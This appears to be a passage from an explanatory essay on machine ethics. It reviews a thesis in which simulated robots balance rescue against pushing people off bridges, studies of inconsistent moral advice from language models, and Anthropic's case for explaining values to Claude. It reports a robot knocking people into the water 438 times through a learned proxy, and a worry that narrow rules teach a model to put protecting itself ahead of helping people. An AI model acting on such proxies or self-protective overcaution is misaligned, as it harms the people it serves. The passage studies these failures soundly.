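On the original bridge, the robot with reasons pushed someone in all 44 runs in which its two rules conflicted and in no others. The other robot waited a moment for the person to move and still reached the drowning person in time. It also carried out more rescues, partly because it had learned where people would fall in and went there to wait for them, while the first robot often completed its delivery before anyone fell.

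When Dargasz moved the dangerous spot, both robots mostly failed. The robot with reasons still reached the verdict that it should rescue the person in the water, but it went to the old place. She could fix this by retraining only the part that carries out rescues, whereas the other robot needed recalculated reward weights and complete retraining. The experiment shows that a robot can still reach the right verdict in a new situation even when it can't yet act on it.

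In another test, she moved the person blocking one bridge onto the other bridge. Without retraining, the robot pushed that person 438 times in 1,000 runs and never registered a conflict between its rules. Its rule was still correct, but the component that should have detected pushing had learned to identify the dangerous bridge instead.

Giving rescue strict priority also had drawbacks. Dargasz made the outcomes uncertain, so that a collision pushed someone into the water half of the time and a person in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step. In 1,000 runs that each started from a conflict, the robot pushed someone in 456 times and completed the rescue 761 times. When she raised the chance of drowning to 30%, it still pushed someone in 450 times but completed only 413 rescues. If waiting one step would have cleared the bridge, the chance of a successful rescue would have fallen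 from about 76% to 68% with the lower drowning risk and from about 41% to 29% with the higher one. Either reduction seems worth accepting to avoid a 45% chance of knocking someone into the river.

Dargasz defends the priority by arguing that the judge doesn't know these probabilities. That is reasonable before the tests, but a judge who saw the results would have reason to change the priority. Dargasz considers letting the judge use test results, but worries that the robot would then learn lessons that apply only to one layout. A rule that mentioned probabilities might avoid both problems, though it would be longer.

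The thesis gives good evidence of simplicity, since the robot's morality consists of two rules and one priority that anyone can inspect. It tests correctness only against the judge, a short program without the hesitation and contradictions of human judges. It tests extrapolability only partly, because the layouts changed but the kinds of relevant facts didn't, and the robot received data from the simulation showing when someone was on the bridge or in the water. The thesis didn't test whether the robot could detect that a new kind of fact mattered, or learn from several human judges who disagreed.

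### Language models and explained values

Large language models give moral advice on almost any subject, so researchers have looked instead at whether the advice stays the same when the wording changes. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found that most of the models they tested tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, while people did not. Such a model might answer "no" when someone asks whether she should report a colleague, and "no" again when she asks whether she should keep quiet about him. The models' advice also favoured inaction more strongly than people's did.

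Developers have since replaced those models, so the result is limited evidence about current ones, but it shows why a single wording is not enough. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly under each of two wordings, and its errors under the two are independent, it will contradict itself on 18% of the questions. A test with one wording per question would measure the 90% accuracy but miss the contradictions. A model that gives the same answer under every wording may still be wrong every time. Rewording tests one part of extrapolability, which is whether irrelevant changes leave the verdict alone. It does not test whether relevant changes alter the verdict as they should, or whether the original verdict was correct.

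Some developers hope to improve extrapolation by explaining values to a model instead of giving it a list of rules. Anthropic takes this approach in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The company accepts that rules are more predictable, that breaches of them are easier to spot, and that it is harder to argue a model out of them. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions for those reasons. But it argues that rules often fail to cover new situations and lead to bad results when followed rigidly, while a model that understands the considerations behind a rule can weigh them itself.

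Anthropic also worries about what a model infers from a narrow rule. If developers train a model always to recommend professional help when people discuss their emotions, even when this doesn't help them, the model may learn more generally that protecting itself matters more than helping people. This general lesson resembles the overhypotheses that Ayars and Nichols describe.

These are stated reasons for using the method, not measurements of how well it works. They are plausible, since a stored reason can settle new cases that a bare verdict leaves open, as the precedents about promises showed. But a model could also learn to repeat an explanation without applying it. To find out, developers could train two copies of a model on the same verdicts, giving one the explanations and the other only the rules. They could then test both on cases where following the rule would defeat its purpose,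 such as when a bereaved woman who already sees a therapist asks for help with a eulogy. The judges should see each case in several wordings and shouldn't know which copy wrote each answer. The test should also include clever but bad arguments for an exception, because Anthropic itself expects rules to do better in those cases.
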